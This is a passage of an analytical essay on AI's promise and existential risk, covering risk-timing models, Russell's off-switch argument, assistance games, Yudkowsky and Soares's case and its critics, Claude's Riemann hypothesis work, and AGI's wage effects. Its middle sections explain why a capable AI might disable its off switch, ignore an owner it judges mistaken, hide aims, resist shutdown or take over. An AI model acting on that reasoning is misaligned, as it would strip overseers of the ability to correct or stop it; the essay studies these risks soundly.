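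Humanity could also delay the launch while safety work lowers the risk, and Bostrom's later models include this option. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it. Waiting a year then lowers everyone's chance of being killed by AI by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and a launch would have saved four out of five of them, or 2% of everyone. The benefit and harm of waiting a year are therefore nearly equal, and the best wait in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, a year of safety work removes five percentage points, and it is worth waiting more than nine years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then perhaps pause before using it fully. He stresses that his models don't on their own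 support any particular policy.

Delay also leaves humanity exposed to other catastrophes. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and counter engineered diseases. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such dangers against the risk from AI itself. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and safety work again removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, waiting makes sense until the AI risk falls to about 1%. After that, another year adds more danger than it removes. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

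This argument only works if AI reduces the other dangers, and Amodei doubts that it will reduce some of them. He sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently favour peace or democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict and is very useful for propaganda and surveillance.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g*, but each year of using it carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to use it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. People survive with probability e^(−δ*T*), and if they do, they consume e^(*gT*) times as much as today from then on.

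Jones writes *u*(*c*) for the value of living a year at consumption *c*, and sets the value of being dead at zero. The best point to stop, *c**, is where

*v*(*c**) = *g*/δ, with *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

Here *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little extra consumption, so *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so their *v* is about 6. Another year of AI raises consumption by the fraction *g* and carries a chance δ of losing something worth *v* times consumption. Continuing is worthwhile as long as δ*v* is less than *g*. As people get richer, *v* rises, because a year of life is worth more to them and extra money is worth less.

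Jones sets *g* at 10% and δ at 1%, and says he made up the risk figures. With these values, people should stop when *v* reaches 10. How rich they will be by then depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The formulas below set today's consumption to 1.

- If γ is 1, *v* = 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 only when people are e^4, or about 55, times as rich. That takes 40 years of AI and a 33% risk of extinction.
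- If γ is 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, after four and a half years and with a 4% risk.

If δ is 2%, then *g*/δ is 5. Americans' *v* is already higher than that, so they shouldn't use the AI at all. Doubling δ, a made-up number, changes the answer from 40 years to none, even when γ is 1.

In a second model, society takes the risk only once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Jones works out the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for different benefits, including consumption so large that he treats it as infinite:

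| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The answers vary so much because, for some values of γ, there is a limit to how much money can improve a year of life. When γ is 2, *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. A year of life is worth 6 today, and even infinite consumption can't raise it above 7. Someone who risks a life worth 6 per year for one worth 7 should accept at most a one in seven chance of losing everything. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. When γ is 1, there is no limit to the value of a year of life, and enough money can make up for any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists often assume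 that γ is above 1.

Extra income adds little to years that are already nearly as good as money can make them, but longer lives add more years. With Jones's numbers, halving the death rate makes the future worth about a third more, which alone would justify a risk of about one in four.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a much lower discount rate cuts that risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double. Jones explains this with a world in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. Its population doubles, so someone who simply adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to get there. Many people will see this as a reason to distrust adding up well-being. Jones notes that his model treats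 a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that people who think the chance of extinction is worse would accept less risk.

If γ is 2 or more, wealth alone, however great, justifies a risk of at most a few percent. The case for accepting more risk rests almost entirely on medicine. These conclusions apply to average Americans. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk because extra consumption benefits them more, but his formula is unreliable for them. With γ at 2, it assigns a negative value to the life of anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. This absurd result applies to many of the people who would gain most from growth.

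The model also leaves out the option of making AI safer first. Houlden (2024) added that option in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and his corrected results favour a pause in some cases.

### Who benefits and who agreed

Optimists have a better answer on sharing medicine than on sharing income. Amodei thinks it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. People have spread health benefits this widely before, when they eliminated smallpox, and some advances, such as a malaria vaccine given only once, would be easier to spread than today's treatments. Sharing income is harder because it depends on who owns the AI and whether people still have work. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares what Altman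 and the investor Ray Dalio said on a podcast. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be concentrated among a few people.

Consent is a more serious problem for the argument from delay. A heart patient decides about their own operation, but a few companies and governments would decide about superintelligence for everybody. An average can also hide who is harmed. If a launch killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom uses the simple model only as a starting point, and he acknowledges that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. But people don't always want what such a model implies they should. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so he has fewer years to lose than most. In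 *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent under present circumstances, and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Optimists can reply that a ban would also impose a choice on people who never agreed to it, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk. This is a fair point about existing people, and it means no policy can have everyone's consent. But it doesn't apply to future generations, who can't be asked and would lose everything in an extinction. Bostrom leaves them out of these calculations.

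Narrower systems might also provide most of the benefits. AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize. Russell thinks general-purpose AI would be worth far more than a collection of such tools, because it could carry out a whole project. Amodei makes the same argument about biology, where he wants AI to design and run experiments as well as analyse the data. They are probably right about the total value, but the argument from delay depends on the benefits that narrower systems can't provide.

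In Bostrom's example, people expect the death rate from ageing to fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would at today's death rate. He thinks AI short of superintelligence is unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to spread. But trials would also delay a superintelligence's cures, and his models assume that the death rate falls as soon as it launches. If its cures took ten years to reach patients, hurrying would save fewer of the people who are dying today.

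## The case that people would lose control

Bostrom and Jones model the risk from AI as a number, and neither model depends on how AI would kill people. The usual explanation is that people would lose control of it. Russell expects this to happen because engineers build machines to achieve fixed objectives, and nobody can write those objectives down completely. He thinks a different kind of machine would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, are more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers using today's methods can't choose what a machine will pursue, however carefully they word its objective, and that nobody should build superintelligence.

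### Fixed objectives

Russell's argument has four steps:

1. Engineers build machines to achieve fixed objectives.
2. People can't state everything they want, so the objective leaves something out.
3. The more capable the machine is, the more damage it does to whatever the objective leaves out.
4. A capable machine has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off.

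AI shares the standard model with several older fields. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists maximise welfare. According to Russell, AI researchers started from a reasonable definition of human intelligence, which is that people act intelligently when they do what is likely to achieve their own objectives. In his view, the mistake was to apply this definition to machines, whose objectives have to come from someone else.

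*Artificial Intelligence* uses the Greek myth of King Midas to show how an objective can leave things out. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and regretted it after touching his food, his drink and his family. He described his wish accurately as far as it went, but left out conditions so obvious that he never thought of them and a human servant would have filled them in without asking.

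Greater ability makes such gaps more dangerous. Suppose a program controls the pumps that carry water from a river to some wheat fields, and its objective counts only wheat. If the pumps can take a tenth of the river, the fish survive and nobody notices the omission. If the program can also order bigger pumps, it will take the whole river, as long as the extra water grows any more wheat. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) gave the extreme case of a machine that prevents climate change by eliminating humans, because they cause it.

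The owner of the pumps could still switch them off, unless the program prevents it. Russell's slogan for this problem is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If a robot always succeeds in fetching coffee unless someone switches it off, which happens one time in ten, disabling the switch raises its success rate from 90% to 100%. This makes disabling the switch the better plan even if the robot has no fear of death, and the same arithmetic applies to almost any objective that takes time to achieve. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) remark in *The Off-Switch Game* that switching off an advanced system may be no easier than beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players.

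This last step depends on the kind of system. A route planner on a phone has a fixed objective, but it can't represent its own off switch or do anything about it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more resources or continued operation may help a system with its task, but whether it pursues them depends on the system and its constraints. It doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power. The argument applies to machines that plan over long periods in the open world, which AI companies are now trying to build.

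Machines wouldn't have to be hostile for people to lose control. Russell and Norvig compare the situation to that of gorillas. Humans never set out to control the future of gorillas, and most people wish them well. Gorillas lost control anyway, because humans were more capable and wanted the forest for other purposes. In his 2024 talk, Russell said that we can't keep power forever over something more powerful than ourselves. He therefore asks what problem people could give a machine and be sure to like the result, however well the machine solved it.

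### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Russell's candidate is an assistance game, the formal version of the proposal in his and Norvig's 2020 textbook. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed the idea with Russell and others, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a person and an AI system share the goal of doing what is good for the person, but only the person starts out knowing what that involves. The system has to find out, and its ultimate source of information is human behaviour, according to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

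Such a machine would treat Midas's request as evidence of what he wanted, not as a complete statement of it. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Russell suggested that the machine would have told Midas he probably wanted only a few objects turned to gold, perhaps ones he pointed at while saying a magic word.

The best-known result about these machines concerns the off switch. Chapter 16 of the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook covers it, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a simple case that Russell also used in *Human Compatible*. An assistant is deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel room. It treats every value from −40 to +60 as equally likely to be what the room is worth to the owner. Doing nothing is worth 0.

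If the assistant books the room without asking, the expected value is the midpoint of the range:

(−40 + 60) ÷ 2 = 10

It could instead propose the booking and let the owner stop it. There is a 60% chance that the owner would like the room, and in that case its average value is 30. There is a 40% chance that the owner would dislike it, in which case the owner says no and the result is 0. The value of deferring is therefore

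0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Deferring to the owner is worth 8 more than acting, because the owner blocks the bad bookings, which make up 40% of the possibilities and have an average value of -20. A machine whose only goal is to satisfy the owner's preferences therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

A standard machine doesn't account for this because its designers would normally replace the range with its average, 10, and use that as the value of booking. In most problems, using the average doesn't change what the machine does, which is partly why AI researchers paid so little attention to uncertainty about objectives. It does matter when the machine can learn more before it acts, and an owner who reaches for the switch gives it information about what the owner wants.

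Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always judges correctly, deferring to them is never worse for the machine than acting or doing nothing. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The reasoning matches a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, two years after his paper on ultraintelligent machines. Good showed that a rational person should never expect free information to make a decision worse.

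### When people make mistakes

Owners don't always judge correctly. Suppose the owner gets it wrong with probability *p*, sometimes refusing a room they would have liked and sometimes accepting one they would hate. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 30 + 0.4 × *p* × (−20) = 18 − 26*p*

Deferring is worth more than the 10 from booking outright only while *p* is below 8/26, or about 0.31. If the owner is wrong more often than that, the assistant books the room without asking. If the owner decides by tossing a coin, *p* is 0.5 and deferring is worth 5, half the value of booking outright, because the owner's decisions convey no information and cancel half the bookings at random.

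The value of deferring also depends on which mistakes the owner makes. Suppose an owner is always wrong about rooms worth between −10 and +10 and always right about the rest. The owner is then wrong 20% of the time, but deferring is still worth 17 because the mistakes are all about rooms that hardly matter. If the same number of mistakes were spread evenly over all the rooms, deferring would be worth only 12.8.

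A machine is sometimes right not to defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler has none, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. But an overconfident machine could wrongly treat adults the same way and not let them switch it off.

The hotel example shows how quickly this could happen. In the table below, the range of possible values stays 100 points wide, but the assistant becomes more confident that the owner would like the room.

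| Possible values | Chance the room is a bad choice | Value of booking | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which the assistant stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −25 to 75 | 25% | 25 | 28.1 | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Neth uses the third of these cases to argue that nobody can count on deference. Even if an owner is wrong only 2% of the time, an assistant that is 90% sure would go ahead rather than defer. Yudkowsky had earlier made a related objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. An assistance-game machine defers because it has something left to learn, so it has no reason to defer once it has learned all it expects to learn.

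A defender can reply that this is harmless if the machine has learned the truth, since a machine that knows exactly what people want, and everything else they know, doesn't need an off switch. But people want the switch for cases in which the machine is confident and mistaken. Its confidence depends on its starting beliefs, and Neth thinks it is probably as hard to give a machine the right starting beliefs about human preferences as to give it the right objective. If so, Russell's proposal has moved the difficulty from the objective to the starting beliefs. Neth's example is a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that was fairly sure people would accept this could carry it out without asking, and nobody could reverse it.

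Listening is also different from obeying, although the two are equivalent in the original result, where the owner is a perfect judge. Good's theorem gives a machine a reason to hear what its owner thinks, but no reason to comply if it decides that the owner is confused. In the 90% case, with an owner who is wrong 2% of the time, the assistant loses nothing by listening, but it will book the room whatever the owner says.

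Designers could make the machine less certain of its owner's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows as it has more actions to choose from. In their model, the machine can learn about the owner's preferences only from the switch. They note that a machine with other sources of information might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide.

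### From the model to a real system

A bigger gap in the proposal is that the off-switch result describes how a certain kind of machine would behave but not how to build one. The companies train large neural networks on text and then reward them for good answers. Neth observes that nothing in the design of these networks obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. So engineers can't set a network's uncertainty about human preferences to the right level, because they don't know where in the network to find it, or whether it exists.

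Russell has made some progress here. In 2024 he reported that researchers had built an assistance-game system for the video game *Minecraft* that works out what a player is building and helps with it. But he said at the time that he was not ready to tell people to replace ChatGPT with such a system. A player stacking blocks also gives fairly clear evidence of what they want, while people's preferences are generally harder to infer. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose. Human preferences also change, so a machine could do well by shaping people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy.

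People often give one another incomplete instructions and correct them as they go, so critics on the other side might say that the search for a better objective is unnecessary. But this works with employees because they share most of our common sense and can't stop us from correcting them. The off-switch game is valuable because it helps identify when a machine would let us correct it too. It shows that intelligence doesn't inevitably lead a machine to resist being switched off, and it gives designers a definite goal. It falls well short of the "provably beneficial" AI that Russell wants, since the proof covers only machines that meet its assumptions.

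### Systems that nobody designed

Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues had worked on the same problem in 2015, trying to adjust a machine's objective so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best the four could do was make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares thought the trouble began before the choice of objective.

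Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Engineers write the training program but not the system it produces. The program adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can explain in detail why the final numbers work. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted. An engineer who discovers an unwanted aim in one can't remove it by deleting a line of code, because no line of code is responsible for it.

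Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training doesn't determine what a system will want. If companies reward success at long and difficult tasks, they will get systems that pursue goals persistently, because such tasks require persistence. But many different goals would lead to the same behaviour during training, and so to the same scores. They compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar and a desire for sex. Those worked well enough at the time, but people later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception, which someone who had seen only the selection process could hardly have predicted.

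A system trained to be helpful might end up pursuing a goal that coincided with helpfulness only in training. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on the book's website, compares such AIs to a new species whose goals are likely to differ from human ones in important ways. Even if it did not dislike people, a superintelligence of this kind would have uses for the land, energy and materials they need, and reason to act against them while they could still shut it down or build a rival.

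The last part of the argument is that nobody could repair the first failure. People made aircraft safe by investigating crashes, but no one would be left to investigate this failure. Engineers can experiment only on systems too weak to take over, and then their methods have to work on the first one that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve when something breaks.

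Russell and the two authors of the book agree that success on the present path could end in extinction. They disagree about where the wrong aim comes from:

| | Russell's original argument | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Where the wrong aim comes from | Designers supply an incomplete objective | Training produces aims that nobody chose |
| Whether a better objective would help | Yes, if the machine is unsure what people want | Not with current methods, which can't reliably install any objective |
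| What people should do | Build a different kind of machine | Not build superintelligence |

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an assistance game doesn't help. It requires a machine that wants to satisfy human preferences while being unsure what they are, and engineers would still have to find a way to give the machine that aim. Training could instead produce a system that defers to people throughout training for some other reason.

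Russell has some sympathy with this complaint. In his 2024 talk, he compared making today's systems safe after they are built to making safe whatever is inside an alien spaceship that has just landed. He wants engineers to build AI from parts they understand, so that they can analyse the whole system as they would a nuclear power plant. So the disagreement is partly about whether anyone could build superintelligence that way, and whether companies would wait for it.

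### Three weak points

In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, replied to an earlier version of the argument. He accepted that people might have to get some things right at the first critical attempt. But he thought Yudkowsky often moved from this to the different claim that people can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. Weaker systems also deceive their users and exploit flaws in their objectives, so researchers can study these problems and test solutions. This is a strong reply, but how much it reassures depends on how similar the last safe system is to the first dangerous one. The space probe comparison supports Christiano as much as the book, because engineers do land probes on other planets, usually after learning from earlier crashes.

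Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized the comparison with evolution in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), arguing that developers have far more influence over a network than evolution had over our ancestors. Evolution could act only on genes, so it could not control most of what a person learns in a lifetime. Developers choose all of a system's training data, can read and change every number inside it, and can run it in as many test situations as they like. They might be compared to dog breeders, who have produced animals that are reliably friendly to people.

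Belrose and Pope are right that evolution is a poor guide to how far training will miss its target. But developers can read every number in a network without understanding it, and they can't count on seeing how it behaves when it thinks it is alone, as a breeder can with a dog. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that training miss its target by enough to matter once a system is very powerful, even if it misses by less than evolution did. Neither evolution nor dog breeding shows how far training would miss.

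The argument also has many steps. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others, and that extinction needs its own explanation, because people live in many places and can adapt after a disaster. Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of four steps, assuming the earlier ones are true: training won't fix a system's aims, those aims will conflict with ours, the system could win, and nobody could recover. The overall probability is then about 66%. That is more than enough to justify drastic action, but it is well short of the near-certainty in the book's title. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the figures should be higher, because there are many ways for things to go wrong and few for them to go right.

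### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for many years, rejects both versions. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay in *Scientific American*, that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. The most intelligent people are not the ones who most want power. Humans want to dominate because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank and resources. Machines didn't evolve, so they would not have that wish unless someone put it there.

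This answers the usual film plot, in which a computer becomes clever enough to resent its makers, but it doesn't answer Russell's argument about the coffee robot. That robot has no interest in rank and disables its switch as a means to something else. LeCun also argues that engineers would be foolish to build a powerful machine with a single open-ended objective, and would add guardrails that rule out harmful behaviour. Guardrails would help, but each one is another statement of what people want, and it can have gaps of its own. For example, a rule against disabling the switch wouldn't stop the robot from persuading its owner never to use it.

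LeCun's account of where the drive comes from now raises a different problem, because the leading systems learn from people who have it. Russell has changed his argument to reflect this. He now says the standard model describes the field from the late 1950s until about 2020, when researchers started making machines by imitating people. In November 2026 he told a conference in India that companies are in effect producing "imitation humans", as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. The people who wrote the training data wanted to be rich, stay alive, find a spouse, win votes and gain power, and he thinks machines trained on it will probably have the same objectives.

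Russell's reasoning, which he set out in 2024, is that the simplest way to imitate something is often to work as it does. If people's goals explain what they write, then a system that learns to write like them may acquire something like those goals. Russell thinks it would then pursue them for itself instead of helping people achieve them. For example, it is normal for a person to want to find a spouse, but a chatbot that tries to persuade its user to marry it has gone wrong.

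In the same interview, Russell cited tests in which systems acted to avoid being switched off. He said such behavior might end with AI systems taking over the internet and in effect holding humanity to ransom, because people could get rid of them only by shutting the internet down. He estimated that a shutdown would cost tens of trillions of dollars, and that thousands or even millions of people might die as supply chains collapsed.

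Russell's new argument does not require anyone to write a bad objective, which was the weakest premise of his old one. But it is less certain than he makes it sound. People write as saints, cowards and villains, and a system that can imitate all of them need not share the aims of any one. Companies also train their models after the imitation stage to act as assistants, which may weaken the human aims or only hide them. And human writing is full of affection, fairness and guilt, which a system could pick up along with ambition. If Russell is right about imitation, the systems' aims might be more familiar than the alien ones that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. That would be some comfort, though people with too much power have sometimes harmed others.

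### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

In one of the oldest examples in this debate, an AI program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the resources of the Earth to build more powerful supercomputers. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* quotes the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which credits the example to Marvin Minsky. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a later version in which the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. The objective contains nothing hostile, but it sets no limit on how much of the world the machine may use.

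People did not lose control when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The work took six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Alpöge then asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the people who checked the proof did take a precaution. They worked from an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't affect the result.

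An earlier attempt is a better test of Minsky's idea, because the machine failed. In August 2026, Anthropic described how an employee who was not a mathematician told a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and checked one another's work. The employee mostly sent encouragement. Claude still couldn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

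Minsky's machine would have looked for more computers in that position, but Claude wrote up the smaller result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This counts against the crude form of the argument, in which any capable system with a hard enough goal will seize whatever might help. It also suggests that a request in ordinary language doesn't turn into a fixed objective that overrides everything else. Claude had learned from a great deal of human writing that people who ask someone to try a maths problem don't normally want it solved by any means necessary.

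But Claude differed from Minsky's machine in two ways. Its developers hadn't built it solely to maximise the chance of a proof, so Russell's first step didn't apply. It also almost certainly couldn't have taken over the Earth's resources even if it had tried, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a more powerful system would do.

How far the evidence should move someone depends on what they expected. Suppose someone thought it 50% likely that people would lose control of superintelligence. If they expected a 90% chance of an AI grabbing for computers during the work on the hypothesis if the danger was real, and no chance if it wasn't, the absence of a grab should lower their 50% to about 9%. If they expected only a 5% chance of that early sign, they should lower it to about 49%. Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the second case, since they expect a clever system to wait until it can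 win, so the result should barely change their view. This follows fairly from what they believe, but it also means that years of good behaviour could never do much to reassure them, and critics can reasonably ask what evidence would.

Yudkowsky took the proof as bad news for another reason. In a comment quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. The material isn't yet weapons-grade, but the same process may enrich it further. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can test, including improving AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, drew a similar lesson and finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without limits, according to Business Today's *Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*.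 Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests, however, that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, and that a system could prove the hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

In 2024 Russell proposed a safer design, which he calls a formal oracle. It does nothing but choose the next valid step in a piece of reasoning, so it can tell people only what follows from the information they supply, and it can't lie to or manipulate them. Russell thinks engineers could prove such systems safe fairly easily and still get enormous economic value from them. The Riemann proof gives some reason to expect that value, since people could check the result by computer without having to trust the AI that found it. It gives less reason to expect that companies will accept the restriction, because in the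 August attempt Claude ran its own programs and downloaded 54 papers from the internet, and a formal oracle could have done neither.

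## The case that success could do harm even if machines obey

Even if engineers solve the control problem, so that every AI system does what its owner wants and stops when told to, success could still go badly for most people. They might have no work that anyone would pay for, and governments and companies might stop needing them. A few people might use obedient machines to rule the rest. Russell and Norvig's early lists of risks included job losses, too much leisure and, from 2010, deliberate misuse, but not people slowly losing their influence or skills.

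### Wages when machines can do everything

Russell is less relaxed about jobs than he and Norvig were in 2003. According to Mint, he told the conference in India in November 2026 that it is a "fallacy" to say new jobs will appear. He accepts that they always have before. But when tractors replaced farm workers, people could move to mental work, and he doesn't see a third kind of work for them once machines do both physical and mental work.

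Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also advises Anthropic, worked out what would happen to pay in such an economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that people know how to do every kind of work with enough computing power, or "compute", and that the supply of compute keeps growing. A worker is then worth the compute they save. In the simplest version of the model,

wage = *A* × *α*

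total output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *α* is the compute needed to replace one worker, *A* is the output from one more unit of compute, *Q* is all the compute in the economy, and *H* is the compute needed to replace all the workers.

A hypothetical economy has 100 workers. Replacing each one would take 30,000 units of compute, and each unit produces $1 of output a year. Each worker earns $30,000 a year, or $3 million in total. If the economy has 3 million units of compute, workers receive half of its output. If compute then grows a hundredfold, output rises to $303 million, but each worker still earns $30,000. Workers together now receive about 1% of output, and the owners of the computers receive the rest.

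Wages don't fall to zero in this model, because the compute that could replace a worker is useful elsewhere. Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below what they were before AGI. If they did, some workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce.

But the zone would need land, energy and materials. Suppose a farmer grows wheat worth $40,000 on land that rents for $10,000, and keeps $30,000. If companies want the same land for data centres and the rent rises to $35,000, the farmer keeps only $5,000. Restrepo accepts that his argument doesn't hold when other resources are scarce. He expects the damage to be limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because people own these resources and would collect the higher rents. People as a group would collect them, but a farmer who owns no land would not.

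In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also point out that he compares the AGI economy with one in which machines do no work. Today's economy is already partly automated, and many workers may earn more in it than they would in either of the others. Suppose a hospital pays a specialist $200,000 because no machine can do the job, and the compute to replace the specialist would cost $50,000. In Restrepo's own model, the specialist's pay falls to $50,000 as soon as someone works out how to automate the job. His guarantee covers only total wages, so this could happen to a great many people without breaking it.

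People might keep some work because customers want a human to do it. Philip Trammell, an economist, calls such goods "human-intrinsic" in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* and gives the example of a concert, where human performers are part of what the audience pays for. If people spend a larger share of their income on such goods as they get richer, labour could keep some of that income. Restrepo doubts that the preference is very strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". He is probably right about medicine, but his argument is much less convincing for concerts, or for sport, the example Thompson and colleagues use. It is hard to say how many people could make a living this way, but the number may be small because audiences tend to want the same few stars.

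Optimists have a stronger reply for the next few decades, which is that pay can rise even while labour's share of output falls. Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share, so if output per worker doubles and the share drops from 60% to 50%, pay rises by two thirds. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that the share is still above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so more automation should raise pay in all of them. In their model, however, once the share is below that level, further declines reduce wages. If labour's share fell from 60% to 1%, output per worker would have to rise sixtyfold just to keep pay where it was.

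### The labour market in 2026

The overall figures suggest that the economy still needs people. US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025 (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%*, 2026). There was slightly more than one job opening for every unemployed person (The Straits Times, *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*). The low unemployment rate makes the economy look somewhat stronger than it is, because 178,000 people left the workforce that month. Hourly pay also had its smallest annual rise in almost six years. But economists attribute much of the change in the workforce to retirement and the crackdown on immigration.

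*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the records of a large payroll company to track workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap, which was 15% a year earlier, comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. It is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of to help them work.

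Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before most people used AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But it remains when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, so neither the technology sector nor interest rates fully explains it.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for similar damage in US unemployment figures and didn't find it. They compared June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work, with the same months in the four previous years. Unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped, and it had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted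 a job but weren't actively looking.

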